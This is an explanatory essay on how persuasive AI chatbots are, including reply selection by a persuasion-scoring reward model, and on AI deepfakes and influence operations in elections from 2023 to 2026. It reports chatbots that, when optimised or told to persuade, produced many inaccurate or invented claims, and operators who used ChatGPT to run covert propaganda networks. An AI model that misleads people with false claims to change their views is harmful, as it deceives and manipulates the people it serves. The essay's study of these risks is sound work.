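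Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

They also ran an experiment close to the one needed to test Knight's argument. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This method skips the last step of ordinary training on ratings, which is to change the chatbot itself.

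This help raised the persuasion effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Knight's idea therefore works, but it helps weak models most. That is still bad news, because open models like Llama are the hardest to police.

Telling the chatbot to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. More elaborate techniques, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points, though this figure is a correlation.

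Many of these claims were wrong. Overall, 81% were rated accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to argue with information. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims in a few minutes, compared with about one in the average condition.

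However, lying does not seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims more likely arise because a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones, an explanation Waldron attributes to David Rand, a senior author of both studies.

These results strengthen Knight's complaint about secrecy. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Later training is the likely cause, but OpenAI does not publish enough about it for outsiders to work out what changed. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies by Vargiu and Nai (2025), calls for companies to disclose the goals of this training, which would be more useful than disclosing a model's size.

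### Chatbots against expert persuaders

In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer chatbots against skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

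The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

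The same team tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to give money, which is closer to Knight's commercial worry. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, a chat with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a chat with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. It's easier to give away a small bonus than your own savings, but the experiment did measure behaviour rather than survey answers.

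When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

### From a paid survey to a campaign

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part in a study. In the 2026 tests of political opinion, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long, and supporters of the other side, whose views shift the most, have the least reason to start. Lin and colleagues concede that getting them to engage would be a major challenge. Voters outside a study can also end the conversation early, and they will hear opposing arguments elsewhere.

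The average shift across an electorate is roughly the share of voters who talk to the bot, multiplied by the bot's effect on them. If one voter in fifty had a conversation as effective as those in the 2026 study, the average shift would be about 0.26 points that day and 0.04 points several months later. A campaign could increase the shift by choosing its targets well and reaching them just before the vote, but it would first have to reach them, a step that CounterCloud did not test.

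This objection applies strongly to campaigns and covert operations, but much less to the companies Knight had in mind. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and they come back without anyone paying them. A company that adjusted its chatbot's politics would not need to find an audience, and repeated conversations might offset some of the fading. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the suppliers of persuasive AI, who decide which positions their models will argue for, could gain power. Knight's argument most needs a test of what months of such conversations would do, which their experiments do not measure.

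## What AI fakes and propaganda did in elections

The elections of 2023 and 2024 were the first large test of these worries outside the laboratory. Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote, just as chatbots and image generators had become cheap and easy to use. Some forecasts were extreme. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) quotes one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

The best-known American fake was a phone call to New Hampshire voters in January 2024, in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired the magician faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about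 people eating pets and about the government's response to two hurricanes, did not need AI to spread.

### The 78 deepfakes

Knight's magazine, WIRED, gathered the cases for one of the most useful counts. Its AI Elections Project, which is the magazine's work rather than Knight's, listed known uses of AI to make political content in elections around the world in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, reviewed all 78 entries for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which has no connection with Will Knight.

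Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the cases by intent. They counted a case as deceptive if someone used AI to show a candidate saying something they never said. They counted parody, unintentional chatbot errors, and open uses such as translating a candidate's speech as non-deceptive. By this test, 39 of the 78 cases were not deceptive. In one, a Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a voice clone to read out at meetings. In another, journalists in Venezuela used AI newsreaders to avoid government retribution.

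Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces. The remaining 35 were cases of political deception, a very small number for a year of elections worldwide.

For each deceptive case, the two researchers estimated what it would have cost to make a similar fake without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. At $300 each, someone could have commissioned all 35 political fakes for about $10,000, a small sum for a party or a government. The saving matters more to a lone prankster, or to an operation like CounterCloud that needs hundreds of items a month.

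People who wanted to deceive voters often didn't use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, which found seven times as many cheapfakes (fakes made without AI) as AI-generated items in its collection of false content about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. One entry in WIRED's database turned out to be a video with a hired actor.

The count gives a fake that millions of people saw the same weight as one that hardly anybody saw. It also covers only the cases somebody noticed, and machine-written text is much harder to notice than a strange video. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the database may have gaps, but point out that a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which started earlier, had only 133 entries. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) analysed a separate database and likewise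 found that only a fraction of political deepfakes were deceptive, even around elections.

### The argument of *Don't Panic (Yet)*

The count shows how little happened in 2024, but it doesn't show whether that was luck. Simon and Altay argue that it wasn't, and that the obstacles AI fakes and propaganda faced that year will also protect future elections.

One reason to doubt that AI propaganda sways elections is that mass persuasion is hard. Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. If professional campaigns struggle to persuade voters, a propagandist with a language model should struggle too.

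Chatbots moved opinions much further in experiments, and Simon and Altay accept that they can persuade. But researchers paid people to take part in those conversations, and it is still cheaper to reach voters by ordinary means. They also cite a 2024 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news.

It is no longer safe to assume that few voters hear about politics from AI. Before the 2026 US midterms, a political consultants' foundation found that one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details through an AI search summary, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The surveys used different questions, so the figures don't measure growth.

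The second premise is that the supply of false content already exceeds the demand for it. A small group of people consume most of it and look for it because it fits what they already believe. A larger supply would matter only if some of them could not find enough. More realistic content would also make little difference, since an old photograph with a false caption is usually good enough. Simon and Altay think the source matters more. A poor phone video that the BBC shares will have more impact than a polished one from a stranger, and AI can do little to make a stranger more trustworthy.

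This argument is persuasive for national elections, where voters have more material than they can take in, but weaker for local races about which almost nothing has been published. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more impact in those races, though they see no reason why it would be more effective there than other content.

The third premise is that attention is scarce. A false article has no effect until someone reads it, and it competes for attention with football and films as well as other politics. This is probably the biggest obstacle for a covert operation, whereas an open campaign can at least buy advertising.

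### What reviews like these can miss

An effect that averages close to zero can still matter. Aggarwal and colleagues detected small differences in turnout, and small differences decide some elections. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* points to fakes that would do damage locally or late in a campaign, such as a last-minute attempt to keep people from voting or an invented event that is hard to debunk. The Biden call was one such attempt. Its effect is unknown, and a review of national results probably wouldn't detect it.

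Deepfakes can also do harm without changing anyone's vote. A researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective in 2024 at stirring up partisan animosity and reinforcing false impressions of candidates. People who already dislike a politician may willingly share a fake they don't believe.

The hardest gap to close is the lack of information about operations that nobody has caught. Researchers found one operation, for example, only because its operators were careless.

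In September 2023, someone posted on the X account of Alexei Navalny, the imprisoned Russian opposition leader. More than a week later, an account called Nikki, with a picture of a young woman, replied that it could not fulfil the request because that would break OpenAI's rules on hate speech and harassment. An operator had evidently asked ChatGPT for an insult and posted the refusal by mistake. In *Hey, fellow humans!*, Thomas (2023) used this reply to trace a network of at least 64 accounts that attacked Navalny, his colleague Maria Pevchikh and their anti-corruption foundation. Most posed as ordinary pro-Ukrainian Americans.

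ChatGPT appears to have written the posts from late September. Before that, the accounts kept repeating the same text. People may have done the posting by hand. Fifty-six accounts were active from Monday to Thursday, 45 on Fridays and fewer than ten at weekends. Most of the activity was during office hours in Moscow. Thomas did not find enough evidence to say who was responsible.

Thomas also did not measure how many people saw the posts. On one day in November, 53 accounts posted at least 800 times, but that shows only how active the campaign was. There is little reason to think it achieved much, because it mostly replied to other people's tweets, used hashtags that hardly anyone else used, and gave its accounts no convincing personalities.

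Detection is the more worrying problem, because researchers have traditionally linked fake accounts by finding identical text, and a language model can word every post differently. Thomas thought most of the posts would pass as genuine if a reader saw them one at a time, despite their oddly frequent food metaphors. Somewhat more careful operators could have escaped notice altogether. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that other cases went undetected, but we can't infer from this how many there were or whether they worked any better.

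### GoLaxy and the two operations of October 2026

GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, seems to have had much larger ambitions. Leaked internal documents suggest it has been developing AI-driven campaigns aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues discussed the documents in *The GoLaxy Revelations* (2025), a podcast. Its publisher, Lawfare, describes a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles of people and generates fake personas that are hard to expose.

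If the system works as described, it automatically chooses targets, which CounterCloud did not attempt, as well as writing the material. But internal documents are better evidence of what a company wants to build or sell than of what it has achieved. They don't show how many people in Taiwan or Hong Kong saw the material or whether it changed their minds.

The evidence of reach is better for two operations that OpenAI exposed on October 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* named the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

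The Russian operators targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They ran a fake research organisation whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. Those employees, rather than a chatbot, seem to have produced much of what it published, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough to draw official denials. But they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

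In what they called their greatest success, they used a fake email address to pose as an education authority in Lima. They told Peruvian schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. The story reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

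OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for a campaign that stays within one community or platform, to 6, for one that triggers a policy response or violence. It gave the Russian operation a 5, the highest rating it has given any, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). None of the five operations OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above 2, as Dark Reading reported in *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

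The scale records how far a story travelled, not how many people believed it, and a reaction from a single politician can raise the score a lot. The move from 2 to 5 is therefore not a measure of progress in AI. A person could also have written the email to the schools in a few minutes. OpenAI warns against taking the operators' reports at face value, because they claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

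AI helped the Iranian operation more. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the conflict between the US and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026 they placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. NBC News, cited by NPR, found that at least 21 of the articles appeared in the Middle East Monitor, a British site. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2.

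At its reported pace, CounterCloud would have written 100 articles in five days. The Iranians took more than a year, but they persuaded real editors to publish theirs. The mass-produced comments went almost unseen, which supports Simon and Altay's argument about attention. But the Iranian articles weaken their claim that AI can hardly make a source more trustworthy, because AI helped strangers benefit from the reputation of an established outlet. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled a lot more to write such convincing copy.

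In OpenAI's own view, both operations closely resembled those of "the pre-AI age", except that AI made some of the work easier. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) similarly found that AI had made the production of influence campaigns faster and larger, rather than making the campaigns more sophisticated, as researchers had expected. So far, propaganda organisations have often used AI for routine paperwork. DiResta, for example, describes Iranian state propagandists who used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

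OpenAI can only see activity on its own service, however. An operator who runs an open model, as CounterCloud's developer did, leaves no record there. Lazy and careless operators are probably overrepresented among those OpenAI catches.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns openly used political deepfakes in the US midterms of November 2026 and were their most visible users. Knight's CounterCloud story had reportedly mentioned that ordinary politicians were starting to use the technology. By 2026 they were spending heavily to promote what they made with it.

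The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found that about $50,000 was spent on AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle. By early September 2026, it had identified at least 164 ads that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*). By mid-October there were 220, with at least $137 million spent on them (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). After the vote, total spending was $187 million, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

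These sums mostly paid for showing the ads rather than making them, and they include ads made only partly with AI. The October figures come to about $620,000 per ad. AI made the pictures cheap to produce, but it didn't lower the cost of reaching an audience. The total is also small next to the more than $15 billion spent on American campaigns in the 2024 cycle. But the project considers its own count almost certainly too low, because AI is often hard to spot.

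Many of the ads tried to discredit opponents by association. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes The New York Times as reporting that Republican groups used AI to show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Xinhua describes harsher ads. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed a Republican candidate for governor of Florida hosting a party for Iranian leaders. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in making American elections look bad, but others can check the ads it describes.

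Some viewers would take such an ad as a cartoon and others as a record of real events. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice of AI use, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed false claims about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

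A month after the vote, the spending is much better documented than its effects. The field experiments on advertising suggest the ads changed few votes. But those experiments tested ordinary ads, and a realistic video of something that never happened might work differently. It could also damage a candidate's reputation or make politics nastier without changing the result.

### When warnings make people doubt real video

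Worry about deepfakes can also lead people to doubt real images. In 2024, a viral claim held that photographs of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris event were fake because the crowd's reflection was missing from the side of her plane. The photographs were real, and the plane was angled away from the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024) noted the irony that the claim spread after the public had spent months hearing warnings about a surge of AI deception. This kind of doubt can help public figures who are caught on a genuine recording, because they can dismiss it as AI. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend".

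An experiment by Ternovski and colleagues suggests that warnings about deepfakes can make people more likely to distrust real political videos. The survey experiment measured reactions shortly after people read one warning, so it can't show the effects of years of news coverage. But other evidence gives little reason to think the public is too trusting to begin with. Simon and Altay cite an analysis covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants, in which people were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news.

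Journalists should still cover deepfakes, because a voter who hears a cloned voice on the phone is better off knowing that voices can be cloned. But the experiment is a reason to be specific. A report that identifies a particular fake, estimates how many people saw it and explains how it was shown to be false leaves readers better informed about that fake. A general warning that video can't be trusted applies as much to genuine videos as to fakes. Knight did some of both in his 2019 article on presidential deepfakes, warning of a last-minute fake but also explaining how researchers were learning to detect them.
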